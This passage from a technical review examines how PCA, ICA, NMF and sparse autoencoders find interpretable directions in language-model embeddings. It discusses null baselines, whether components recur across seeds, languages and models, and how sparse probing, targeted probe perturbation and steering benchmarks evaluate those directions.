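which has the same scores and only different directions. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but in small simulations Heap and colleagues found that random nonlinear layers preserved this kind of structure and sometimes made it sparser.

The components of the trained and randomised models differed in a way that the scores did not capture. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each component's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew with depth, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models, the components mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

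Other results are more favourable to the scores. Bricken and colleagues found that automatic scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap between trained and random models among their smallest models. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from one with random weights. Heap and colleagues respond that useful chess concepts, unlike many words, are not necessarily sparse in the input. If so, components of an untrained network should be easy to name mainly when they match properties that are already rare and easy to identify in the data.

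The argument about W applies even more directly to ICA. If W is invertible, whitening removes its effect up to a rotation, so ICA can recover the same scores from xW as from x. An untrained linear layer on top of trained word embeddings would therefore give ICA components with the same top words as the embeddings. PCA lacks this property because W changes the variances, and ordinary NMF may not apply to xW, which can contain negative numbers. These are mathematical predictions, and none of the experiments described here fitted PCA, ICA or NMF to an untrained language model and then had people name the components.

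### How too few samples produce spiky ICA components

ICA can mistake noise for structure when the sample is small, because the scores along a direction that points at one token look heavy-tailed. In whitened Gaussian noise with d dimensions, that token has a score of about √d (about 28 for d = 768), although the scores have variance one overall.

The table gives the result for 768 dimensions. The middle column shows how much of the component's variance comes from that one token.

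| Tokens in the sample | Variance from one token | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 77% | 587 |
| 10,000 | 7.7% | 59 |
| 100,000 | 0.8% | 5.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.6 |

When ICA is run on 1,000 tokens, noise can produce a component with a kurtosis almost twice the 298 of Liu and Han's "after" component. A person reading the top example would see a single striking token and might name the component after it. Recomputing the kurtosis on tokens that ICA did not use would expose such a component, because its scores there would be as Gaussian as those of any other direction.

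Repeated text can make even a large sample behave like a small one. If 20 of a million tokens have the same embedding, perhaps because a licence notice appears 20 times, the direction towards that embedding has an excess kurtosis of about 11 even if everything else is noise. The name "licence notice" would be accurate, but the component might reflect careless sampling more than anything the network represents. Removing duplicates before fitting prevents this.

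### Choosing a null baseline

A null baseline should destroy the structure that the method looks for and keep as much else as possible.

| Method | Null baseline | What it preserves | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance | The variance along every direction | Heavy tails, clusters and all other non-Gaussian structure |
| PCA | Parallel analysis, which compares the eigenvalues with those of data whose columns have been shuffled independently | The set of values of each neuron | Correlations between neurons |
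| NMF | Independently shuffled columns | The set of values of each neuron, including its zeros | Which neurons are active together |
| All three | An untrained network that processes the same texts | The texts, word frequencies and architecture | Everything the network learned |

For ICA, the Gaussian sample needs as many rows as the real one, and ICA must run on both with the same settings. The highest kurtosis across several Gaussian runs shows how much kurtosis overfitting alone can produce. But tokens from the same text are not independent, so ICA can overfit real data more than this baseline suggests. The same Gaussian data can't serve as a baseline for PCA, because it has the same covariance as the real data.

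ICA's axes can beat the Gaussian baseline without being special. Suppose embeddings point in every direction equally often after whitening, but half of them are three times as long as the others. Every direction then has an excess kurtosis of 1.92, and no axis is better than any other. Comparing ICA's axes with random directions in the same whitened data is a better test, because it keeps the real embeddings and changes only the axes.

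It matters that these directions are random after whitening. If one coordinate has variance 100 and another has variance 1, a direction halfway between them in the original space gets 99% of its variance from the larger coordinate. After whitening, each contributes half. Liu and Han drew their random directions before whitening, so those directions mostly reflect the parts of the space with the most variance. How random directions are drawn can have large effects. When Korznikov and colleagues drew random encoder directions from a distribution matching the embeddings' covariance rather than uniformly, the variance explained by one type of SAE fell from 48% to 11%.

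In parallel analysis, the researcher shuffles each neuron's values separately, runs PCA, and repeats this many times. A real component passes if its eigenvalue exceeds, for instance, 95% of the shuffled eigenvalues of the same rank. With 10,000 inputs and 768 uncorrelated neurons of variance one, chance alone makes the largest eigenvalue about

(1 + √(768/10,000))² ≈ 1.63.

A component with 1.5 times the average variance would therefore be unremarkable. Passing the test shows that some neurons are correlated, but if two eigenvalues are close, their axes can still be arbitrary.

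The NMF test uses the same shuffled data, but it measures how much lower the reconstruction error is on the real data than on the shuffled data, with the same number of components. A good fit to the real data means little by itself, because non-negative data have a positive average that one component can capture. For example, if each neuron's values follow an exponential distribution, a single component equal to the average embedding accounts for half of the total squared length, even if the neurons are independent. When the data have many zeros, NMF can also find directions in the shuffled data that involve only a few neurons and look like parts.

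With an untrained network, the researcher can keep the trained token embeddings to test what the later layers add, or randomise them too to test what comes from the texts and the architecture alone. The size of the random weights also matters. Heap and colleagues' randomised models resembled the trained ones more closely when their weights matched the trained weights in mean and variance than when they used the model's original starting weights.

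Baselines made from Gaussian or shuffled data cannot test names directly, because their rows no longer correspond to readable text. Testing names requires random directions in the real embeddings, or components from an untrained network that processed the same texts. Annotators should see these mixed with the real components, without being told which is which or shown the kurtosis. If they named 95% of the real components and 82% of the random ones, 150 of each would be enough to make the difference about three and a half times its standard error.

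## Do the same directions come back in other samples and other models?

A component with a convincing name may still depend on one sample of text or one run of an algorithm. The usual check is to refit the method under changed conditions and look for the same components. Changing the random seed tests whether a component depends on the run, changing the input sample tests whether it depends on the data, and using a second network tests whether it is specific to one model. Standard PCA returns the same axes from the same data every time, so it has to be tested on a new sample rather than with a new seed.

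### Matching two sets of components

Two fits can return their components in different orders, and with PCA and ICA the signs can differ too, so the researcher has to pair the components before comparing them. Within one embedding space, the researcher can measure the similarity of two components by the cosine between their directions. Two networks have different spaces, so the researcher correlates the components' scores on inputs that both networks have processed.

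The rule for pairing components affects their average similarity. Suppose component A has a similarity of 0.9 with C and 0.8 with D, while B has 0.8 with C and 0.1 with D. A greedy rule pairs the most similar components first, A with C, which leaves B with D and an average of 0.5. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, A with D and B with C, for an average of 0.8. If each component is matched to its nearest neighbour, A and B are both matched to C, and the average is 0.85.

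The match expected by chance is rarely zero. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.04, but the best match among 32,768 random directions is about 0.15. For NMF the chance level is far higher because its directions have no negative entries. If the entries of two unrelated directions follow exponential distributions, their cosine is about 0.5. When the comparison uses scores, a researcher can estimate the chance level by shuffling the order of one model's inputs and repeating the whole matching procedure. Choosing the pairs on half of the inputs and measuring their match on the other half prevents lucky matches from inflating the result.

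### Repeated runs of ICA and NMF

ICA starts from a random guess, and Musil and Mareček note that every run gives a slightly different result. Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, dealt with this by using Icasso, a method that Johan Himberg and colleagues developed for brain recordings. Icasso runs ICA many times and correlates the components of different runs, ignoring signs. It then merges the most similar components into clusters, step by step. Each cluster gets a quality index:

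average similarity within the cluster − average similarity to all other components.

If ten components correlate at 0.9 with one another and at 0.02 with the rest, the average similarity within the cluster is 0.91, because it includes each component's similarity of 1 with itself. Subtracting 0.02 gives an index of 0.89. A cluster with a single member would score almost 1, so a report should also give the size of each cluster.

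Li and colleagues ran ICA ten times on 300-dimensional embeddings of 50,000 words in each of three languages and grouped the components into 300 clusters. The index of how reliably a cluster recurred across runs exceeded 0.8 for 118 clusters in English, 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese. So well over half of the components in each language did not recur reliably, even though every run used the same words.

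NMF's result depends on its starting point, and in a 2004 study of gene activity, Jean-Philippe Brunet and colleagues used this dependence to choose the number of components, k. For each k, they fitted NMF many times and assigned every input to its highest-scoring component. They then recorded, in a consensus matrix, the fraction of runs in which each pair of inputs shared a component. If the grouping is stable, nearly every entry is close to 0 or 1. They summarised the stability of each matrix in one number and chose the k at which that number began to fall.

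This procedure favours values of k that split the inputs into clear groups. It also uses only each input's highest score, although one input can contain several parts. Two runs can group the inputs identically but find different directions, so the directions need a separate comparison.

### ICA axes in seven languages

The best-known evidence that ICA axes recur comes from word embeddings. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, used 300-dimensional fastText embeddings of English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, each learned from separate text. They fitted PCA and ICA to 50,000 words in each language alone, then used bilingual dictionaries to compare the axes. For English and Spanish, they correlated all 300 English axes with all 300 Spanish axes across 11,965 translation pairs and matched the axes greedily.

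In plots of these correlations, the paired ICA axes have clearly positive correlations, and most other combinations are close to zero. With PCA, the paired axes correlate less and many unpaired ones correlate too, as we would expect if small gaps between eigenvalues let the axes rotate. The five best-matched ICA axes correspond to first names, ships and the sea, countries, plants, and meals.

The plots show the 100 best-matched axes, a selection that would make any method look better. But PCA went through the same pairing and sorting, so the contrast between the two methods is better evidence than ICA's results alone. Overfitting is also unlikely to explain the ICA axes. In pure noise with 50,000 words and 300 dimensions, a direction that points at a single word would have an excess kurtosis of about 1.8, while the median for the ICA axes ranged from 12 in Chinese to 30 in English.

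The table shows how often each method's top candidate for an English word was a correct translation, averaged over five European languages. The methods in the last two columns learn a map between the languages from known translations, one restricted to rotations and the other allowing any linear map.

| Embeddings | PCA | ICA | Learned rotation | Learned linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained separately | 0.9% | 19.5% | 85.0% | 84.7% |
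| The same, each distorted by a random matrix | 0.6% | 18.6% | 18.7% | 55.3% |
| Aligned across languages beforehand | 2.1% | 43.3% | 78.4% | 78.9% |

ICA does far better than PCA, and the random distortion barely affects it because whitening removes such distortions. ICA matches only the learned rotation, and only after the distortion, although Yamagiwa and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to that of the learned maps. On the original embeddings, a rotation reaches 85%, so word vectors are arranged very similarly in different languages, and ICA's axes recover only part of that similarity.

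The paper's opening example, "ferrari = cars + italian", comes from a separate fit to English embeddings. "Ferrari" scores high on two axes, whose top words are "cars" and "italian", and low on most others. Similarly, "kurosawa" combines "film" with "japanese", and "sushi" combines "japanese" with "dishes". The equation is approximate because the other 298 axes also contribute to the vector. It illustrates how few axes can describe a word, not whether those axes recur.

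Yamagiwa and colleagues also matched the English fastText axes to those of BERT, using 100,000 tokens in context. ICA axes again aligned better than PCA axes. On BERT's axis for ships and the sea, "shore" scored high when it meant the land beside the sea and almost zero in "shore up". They also compared five image networks on 100,000 photographs and used the class names to link the images to words. One axis responded to bottles and beer in several networks, and the matching fastText axis responded to "beer", "bottle" and "wine".

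### Later tests of ICA axes

In their 2024 work on cosine similarity, Yamagiwa and colleagues found more than 100 axes that shared a meaning across GloVe, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Pythia-160m. This extended the result to models that generate text, though only small ones.

Li and colleagues added a significance test. They took the 118 most stable components in each of their three languages and tested which ones matched across languages, correcting for the large number of comparisons. Of the 354 components, 120 (about a third) had a match in at least one other language, and 26 groups of matching components covered all three.

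They also asked five people who knew all three languages whether the matched axes were similar in meaning. They reported a kappa of 0.364 as fair agreement between the axes and human judgement, but kappa measures how much the judges agree with one another beyond chance. Judges who all rejected most of the matches could have produced the same value.

In more recent embedding models, one ICA component usually recurred when ICA was refitted. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, fitted ICA with 32 components to English sentences and their translations, and picked the component on which the two versions differed most. They refitted ICA from eight random starts for each combination of four models and ten languages. The component recurred consistently in all ten languages for two models, in nine for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B,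 and in seven for bge-m3. For Ukrainian in bge-m3, six runs agreed on one component, and the other two agreed only with each other. ICA had apparently found two competing solutions, which a single run could not have revealed.

### Do a network's own axes recur?

Nothing in the architecture singles out the neuron axes of the residual stream, so researchers often assume that those axes are arbitrary. If they were, then after training, the neurons of one model would match those of another no better than randomly rotated axes. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction on 12 language models from six families.

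They recorded each model's residual stream for 627 sentences. For every neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in another, then measured that correlation on held-out sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating the axes, which leaves all distances between embeddings unchanged.

The neurons' own axes gave an average correlation of 0.27, and the rotated axes gave 0.25. Most of the match would therefore occur with any set of axes, because a model has many neurons to choose from. Still, the neurons' own axes had the higher correlation in all 12 pairs of models, by about 0.02 on average. Two copies of Pythia-160M trained from different seeds matched better, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their correlation by a similar amount.

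The same pattern appeared with two other targets, brain activity and linguistic properties. In people reading the same sentences, rotation reduced the average correlation with brain activity from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. For linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is, the neuron axes scored 0.02 to 0.05 higher on average than random rotations.

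de Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the best match. With all the brain's language-responsive voxels included, random axes scored 0.037 in the first experiment, the neuron axes 0.044 and the best rotation 0.057. The neuron axes were therefore about a third of the way from random to the best achievable, and the remaining gap was larger for linguistic properties and other models. A single rotation fitted to all 16 linguistic tasks did about as well as a separate rotation for each, so one much better set of axes exists for all of them.

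The axes of the residual stream are therefore not arbitrary in trained models, but the effect is too small to justify treating each neuron as a unit. Training seems to produce most of the effect. In Pythia models of five sizes, the advantage of the neuron axes averaged 0.003 before training, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end. One possible cause is the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the size of the update for each weight separately and so treats the neuron axes differently from other directions. That the axes are not arbitrary slightly weakens the objection to standardising each neuron before PCA, but it does not show that standardising leads to better components.

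### Sparse autoencoders and their seeds

Many of an SAE's directions depend on the random seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two SAEs with 32,768 directions each, trained from different seeds on one layer of Pythia 160M with the same data in the same order. The Hungarian algorithm paired the directions of the two SAEs twice, once by their encoder vectors and once by their decoder vectors. A direction counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing. By this criterion, 42% of the directions were shared. For an SAE with about 131,000 directions trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

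Adding more seeds only slowly reduced the share of directions unique to one SAE. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the directions in each appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries and more active directions per token reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with the older penalty on score size were more consistent than those that keep a fixed number of the largest scores.

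Shared directions were easier to name on average, but some unshared directions also had accurate names. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 in an automatic test, although its similarity to its counterpart in the second SAE was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the space usefully but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

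Directions that fail to recur may still belong to something that does. If two fits find the same plane but choose axes 45 degrees apart within it, the best cosine for each direction is only 0.71, although the plane has recurred exactly. To test for this, a researcher can take k perpendicular unit vectors spanning each subspace as the rows of U and V, and compute

overlap = ‖UVᵀ‖² / k.

The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and averages k/d for random ones.

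In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in a simulation with known features that each occupied several dimensions. The SAEs recovered the right subspaces but divided them differently from seed to seed. In real models, stable directions carried most of the information needed to reconstruct embeddings and predict text. Unstable directions had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that SAEs can function alike without having the same directions.

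### Stability built in from the start

Older methods look more stable than SAEs. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs on image networks with semi-NMF and with convex NMF, which builds its directions from weighted sums of the data. They ran each method four times and measured stability as the average cosine between matched directions. One common type of SAE averaged only about 0.5 on the image network DINOv2. The older methods were more stable, but the SAEs reconstructed the embeddings better.

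Fel and colleagues interpret the average cosine of 0.5 to mean that roughly half of the concepts recur and the rest are new. The average alone cannot show this, because it would also be 0.5 if every direction had turned by 60 degrees. Paulo and Belrose's results do support such a split in language models, since their cosines fell into a group of close matches and a group of poor ones.

To make SAEs more stable, Fel and colleagues required every direction to be a weighted average of data points, or close to one. Matched directions then agreed much better between runs. But Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found that these runs had all started from the same dictionary, built by k-means clustering. They separated the effect of the constraint from the effect of the shared start. In the table, zero means that two runs produced identical dictionaries.

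| SAE | Distance between runs, image network | Distance between runs, Pythia-160m |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

An ordinary SAE with the shared start was more stable than the archetypal one, so the constraint did not cause the stability. The researchers also trained both types from different random starts on 50 million tokens. The distance between ordinary SAEs fell to about 0.17, while the distance between archetypal SAEs fell from 0.88 to only about 0.35. The experiments covered one class of images and one layer of a small language model, so the constraint might help elsewhere.

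Brzozowski and Chung also point out that cosines can be misleadingly high when the data lie far from the origin, because directions built from data points then all contain the average embedding. In Pythia-160m, different k-means centres had an average cosine of 0.362 before centring and 0.002 after. The same effect could inflate cosines for convex NMF. Non-negative directions also have high cosines by chance, which may partly explain why NMF was more stable than PCA in the 2023 comparison of image classifiers.

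### From recurrence to reality

Even a match between independent runs has several possible causes besides a unit that the networks share.

| Other possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| The runs share a starting point | Different random starts, with the distance between runs tracked during training |
| The fits share inputs | Separate sets of documents, with duplicates removed |
| The training texts share word frequencies and topics | Scores adjusted for frequency, the same analysis on raw word counts, and models trained on different kinds of text |
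| The method or preprocessing favours certain directions | The same fits and matching on untrained networks and on random rotations |
| The matching selects lucky pairs | Separate inputs for pairing and for scoring |

Word frequency is easy to overlook. Suppose a component in each of two models correlates at 0.6 with the logarithm of word frequency, and the two have nothing else in common. Their scores will still correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Comparing different languages does not remove the problem, because common words usually have common translations. If the observed correlation is r, the part that frequency does not explain is

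(r − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36),

so a correlation of 0.50 shrinks to 0.22.

Shared topics are harder to control for. People write about ships, food and religion in every language, so separate models can learn similar axes from similar subject matter. As with the circle of months, finding the same axis in a table of raw word counts would suggest that the axis recurs because of the texts.

A similar question applies to the photographs in Yamagiwa and colleagues' comparison, which came from 1,000 equally common classes. A direction that isolates one class is active on 0.1% of the images and has an excess kurtosis of about 995, so ICA would find such directions in any network that separates the classes well, as standard image classifiers learn to do. Testing photographs of objects outside those classes would show whether the shared axes extend beyond the labels.

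Untrained networks are the best control for biases of the method, especially with ICA. Components of an untrained network can respond to single words, so two untrained networks may have matching components even though neither has learned anything. De Varda and colleagues compared networks before and after training, which rules out this explanation for most of the advantage they found in the neuron axes.

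Their brain data provide a stronger test, because the brain does not share the models' architecture or optimiser. But the brain and the models still processed the same sentences, so properties of the text could produce some of the match, and even the neuron axes reached correlations of only about 0.07.

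## Do the directions predict and change what the model does?

A component can have an accurate name and recur in every model without playing a role in what the models do. Researchers use three tests to look for such a role. Sparse probing measures how well a few scores predict a property of the input. Targeted probe perturbation removes a few components and measures which classifiers become less accurate. Steering adds a direction to the model's activations while it runs.

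### How the tests work

Sparse probing tests whether a few components are enough to detect a class, for example in news articles sorted into classes such as World and Sports. Researchers run each article through the model and average each component's scores over the article's tokens. To detect World articles, they pick the k components whose averages differ most between World articles and the rest, train a linear classifier on those k averages alone, and measure its accuracy on new articles. If the classifier is accurate with only one component, the dictionary has a direction that detects the class by itself.

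Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) starts with one linear classifier per class, trained on the embeddings. The researcher finds the N components most closely tied to World, sets their scores to zero, rebuilds the embeddings and runs all the classifiers again. The result is

(loss of accuracy for the target class) − (average loss for the other classes).

If the World classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% and the others lose 5 points on average, the TPP score is 0.25. The score depends on classifiers the researcher trained, not on the text the model writes.

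In steering, researchers test a direction by its effect on the text the model writes. To steer a model towards baseball, they add a multiple of a direction to its embeddings while it answers an unrelated request, such as one for a poem. If the direction works, the model writes a fluent poem that brings in baseball.

In the earlier network with two features at 15° and 75°, ICA found those directions, while PCA returned 45° and 135°. The table shows how much each test can miss when applied to the first feature, using equal numbers of inputs with and without it.

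| Component | Accuracy at detecting the first feature | What removing it leaves of an input with only the first feature | Effect of adding one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICA, 15° | 100% | Nothing | First +1 |
| PCA, 45° | 95% | First 0.5, second −0.5 | First +0.58, second +0.58 |
| PCA, 135° (pushed towards the first feature) | 95% | First 0.5, second 0.5 | First +1, second −1 |

PCA's axes do almost as well as ICA's in sparse probing, because each misclassifies only one rare kind of input. Steering with either PCA axis raises the first feature but also changes the second. TPP is better at detecting the problem with the 135° axis. When that component is removed, an input with only the first feature has the same embedding as one with only the second, so the classifiers for both features fail together and the TPP score is zero.

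### The verdict of 2023

Much of the poor reputation of PCA and ICA in this field comes from a 2023 paper by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They trained SAEs on 10 to 50 million embeddings from small Pythia models and compared the SAE directions with PCA directions, ICA directions, single neurons and random directions.

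Their main comparison used an early form of automatic scoring. GPT-4 described a direction from five high-scoring passages, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the direction's score on every token of ten other passages, half of them random. They then measured the correlation between the predicted and actual scores. One SAE direction had a correlation of 0.38 with a description about dollar signs. It also responded to pound and euro signs, so a broader description would probably have produced a higher correlation.

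In an early run on an MLP layer with 2,048 neurons, the SAE directions beat every alternative, and neither PCA nor ICA beat the neurons. About the first 30 principal components were easy to describe, but the later ones were no better than neurons. In the residual stream, SAE directions did no better than neurons when the researchers pooled the high-scoring and random passages. Some neurons stay high throughout a passage full of numbers, so a description like "numeric values" predicts which passages score high but nothing about the tokens within them. When the researchers scored the two kinds of passage separately, the SAE directions did better on both. They later compared the methods on all six layers of Pythia-70M and found a clear advantage for SAEs in all but the last layers.

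Cunningham and colleagues also intervened on the model, using sentences in which it has to work out who receives something. They started from the embedding x̄ of an altered sentence and moved selected scores back to their values in the original:

x′ = x̄ + Σᵢ (cᵢ − c̄ᵢ) fᵢ.

Here cᵢ and c̄ᵢ are the scores of direction fᵢ on the original and altered sentences. SAE directions restored the original behaviour with more precise edits than PCA directions did. However, moving every score back restored the embedding exactly with PCA, but left the reconstruction error with the SAE. This experiment was evidence against PCA, while the evidence against ICA came from the descriptions.

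### ICA on an SAE benchmark

Liu and Han argue that the 2023 comparison underestimated ICA because it used a standard FastICA program that often fails to converge on language-model embeddings. Too little data is a less likely cause. The 2023 comparison used far less data for ICA than for the SAEs, but it still used about a million embeddings, as many as Liu and Han used per layer. Liu and Han split each ICA and PCA score s into two non-negative scores, max(s, 0) and max(−s, 0), so that the tests could use both the positive and negative sides of a component.

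One study tested ICA on SAEBench, a widely used suite of tests for SAEs. For sparse probing, it averaged the results over eight datasets and two layers in each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. In all three models, ICA came close to publicly available SAEs and did consistently better than PCA. It also beat ITDA, another dictionary method that takes little compute to train. On one layer of Gemma, the study added SAEs with smaller dictionaries. These scored lower than ICA, so having fewer directions does not by itself explain ICA's result.

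ICA's lead over PCA is the most informative result because, apart from any difference in preprocessing, the two methods differ here only in their axes. ICA's axes evidently concentrate more of the information about these classes in a few scores.

In the TPP test, ICA beat the public SAEs when Liu and Han removed a small or moderate number of components. With ICA, the target classifier lost accuracy quickly and the other classifiers lost little. As they removed more components, the SAEs caught up and sometimes overtook ICA. Liu and Han attribute this to dictionary size. Removing 100 directions takes away 0.6% of an SAE with 16,384 directions. Gemma has 2,304 dimensions, so ICA has at most 4,608 directions when each component's positive and negative sides are counted separately, and removing 100 takes away at least 2%.

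The same explanation weakens the evidence for ICA. An SAE may spread one class over dozens of directions, so removing five would leave most of the class intact. Any method with few components puts more of a class into each one, and PCA has as few as ICA. But Liu and Han left PCA out of this test because ICA and SAEs had done best in sparse probing, so we can't tell whether ICA won because of its axes or its small dictionary. Including PCA and a random rotation of the whitened data would have separated the two explanations.

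### Doubts about the benchmark

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports problems with SAEBench itself. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE from Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed. The last column shows the smallest difference in results between two SAEs, each tested once, that is unlikely to be noise.

| Test | Average result | Smallest reliable difference |
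|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with 1 score | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing with 5 scores | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| TPP with 50 directions removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP with 500 directions removed | 0.345 | 0.039 |

With 50 directions removed, a second SAE would need almost twice the first one's score for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. Five runs of each would reduce the required difference to about 0.03. Noise alone probably doesn't explain ICA's lead, since the same pattern appeared in three models.

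A more serious problem is that TPP may not measure dictionary quality at all. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial embeddings built from 16,384 known directions, then checked whether the SAEs closest to the true directions got the highest TPP scores. The rank correlation was −0.03 with ten directions removed and 0.60 with 500 removed. In the real model, TPP scores with 50 or more directions removed fell as the SAEs trained. In a related SAEBench test, which removes directions to correct a biased classifier, a dictionary made of the true directions scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

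Chanin advises against using either perturbation test. The audit covered only SAEs, so TPP might behave differently when it compares an SAE with ICA. But ICA outscored the SAE when few components were removed, which is also when TPP scores were least related to the true directions. Liu and Han acknowledge the audit and treat TPP as one piece of evidence among several.

Sparse probing tracked the SAEs' true quality more closely. On classes defined by a single true feature, the correlation was 0.70 with one score and 0.76 with four. But very different dictionaries can all do well on this test. With 16 scores, almost every SAE was more than 99% accurate, although their average cosine similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The similar sparse probing results for ICA and SAEs are therefore weak evidence that their directions are equally good.

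### Two dictionaries that partly agree

If ICA and SAEs both found the network's own directions, each ICA component should be nearly identical to an SAE direction. For the 50 components Liu and Han audited in each model, the table gives the lowest, median and highest absolute cosine similarity with the closest SAE direction.

| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
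| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

The lowest cosine similarities are no better than chance, which would give about 0.15 in GPT-2. GPT-2's median of 0.44 is well above that but still means an angle of 64 degrees, so the SAE direction accounts for only 19% (0.44²) of the ICA direction's squared length. Even at a similarity of 0.75, it accounts for only 56%.

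If a network represents each feature along a single direction, two directions 64 degrees apart cannot both be correct for the same feature. At least one dictionary must then be wrong about many features, and both may be. Their partial agreement doesn't show that either is right, because both methods favour scores that are usually small and occasionally large.

A component and an SAE direction can have similar scores even when their directions differ. The SAE direction closest to GPT-2's "after" component has a cosine of only 0.44 with it, but was the most active direction in the SAE on the component's top example. The two apparently detect the same word, yet adding one to an embedding would have a different effect from adding the other. In the pair with the lowest cosine in each model, the SAE direction was not active at all on the component's top example.

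The two methods also tend to divide a sentence differently. In a sentence about a visit to a bank, SAE directions mostly peaked on single tokens, while one ICA component stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". That sentence can reasonably be described either as a sustained financial context or as a series of separate words. We could also test whether a few SAE directions together reproduce an ICA direction, but we would need to compare them with groups of random directions of the same size.

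### PCA in a steering benchmark

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison of steering methods that includes PCA. They steered two Gemma 2 models (2 and 9 billion parameters) towards 500 concepts taken from the public labels of SAE directions. For each concept, they had 72 example texts that contained it and 72 that did not. The steered models answered ten instructions per concept at 14 steering strengths. The researchers chose the best strength using half of the instructions and calculated the final score on the other half.

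A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings a, b and c:

3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c).

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A fluent response that ignores the concept therefore scores zero, as does gibberish about the concept.

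The table also shows how well each method detected the concepts, measured as the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. Difference-in-means takes the average embedding of texts with the concept and subtracts the average of texts without it.

| Method | Detection (chance is 0.5) | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
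| SAE direction with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE direction that best detects the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

In this table, the linear classifier is nearly the best at detection but the worst at steering. Haufe and colleagues' distinction between reading and writing directions predicts this. Choosing SAE directions by how well they detected the examples greatly improved detection but slightly lowered the steering score. A component that does well in sparse probing therefore may not steer the model.

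PCA's low score is weak evidence about components fitted to a whole layer. Wu and colleagues ran a separate PCA for each concept, using only the texts that contained it, and kept the first component. Centring subtracts what those texts have in common, including much of the concept, leaving mainly the differences between them. Adding the texts without the concept made no significant difference, so this version of PCA seems to be a poor way to find a known concept. But they did not fit hundreds of components to ordinary text and choose among them, as a researcher exploring a layer would. PCA still won 43% of its comparisons with the labelled SAE directions, counting ties as half a win. AxBench did not include ICA.

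The SAE result depends heavily on which directions researchers pick and how they label them. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched SAE directions in Gemma 2 9B to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They filtered out directions unlikely to affect the output, kept the 50 best matches from each forum, and chose a separate steering strength for each direction. On several forums, these directions steered about as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, had done in AxBench, but not as well as prompts. A hundred random SAE directions with their public labels did about as badly as before.

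This shows that some SAE directions steer well, but it doesn't show that a typical one does. It also shows that a bad label can make a direction look ineffective. For example, Liu and Han describe an SAE direction in Gemma whose public label is about encouragement. It scored 99.5 on a sentence about a woman's enthusiasm for books, travel, beauty and cheese, and 77.0 when they made the subject male. It scored 40.75 on a sentence about a man's enthusiasm for cars, football and video games. They think the direction represents a gendered kind of narrative, though changing only the gender left most of its response. A steering test that measured only encouragement could miss what the direction does.

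The language model used as a judge can also be wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen found that it had rated several on-topic responses zero for the concept.

### Steering with semi-NMF

Shafran and colleagues ran the main steering test of the NMF family, using the sparse semi-NMF that also found groups of neurons for the weekdays. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B the prompt "I think that" and amplified one direction at a time. They set the strength by how much this changed the model's next-token predictions, which makes it comparable across methods. They generated eight texts for each combination of seven strengths and two signs, or 112 texts per direction. GPT-4o mini rated the texts for the concept and for fluency, and they kept each direction's best combination of strength and sign.

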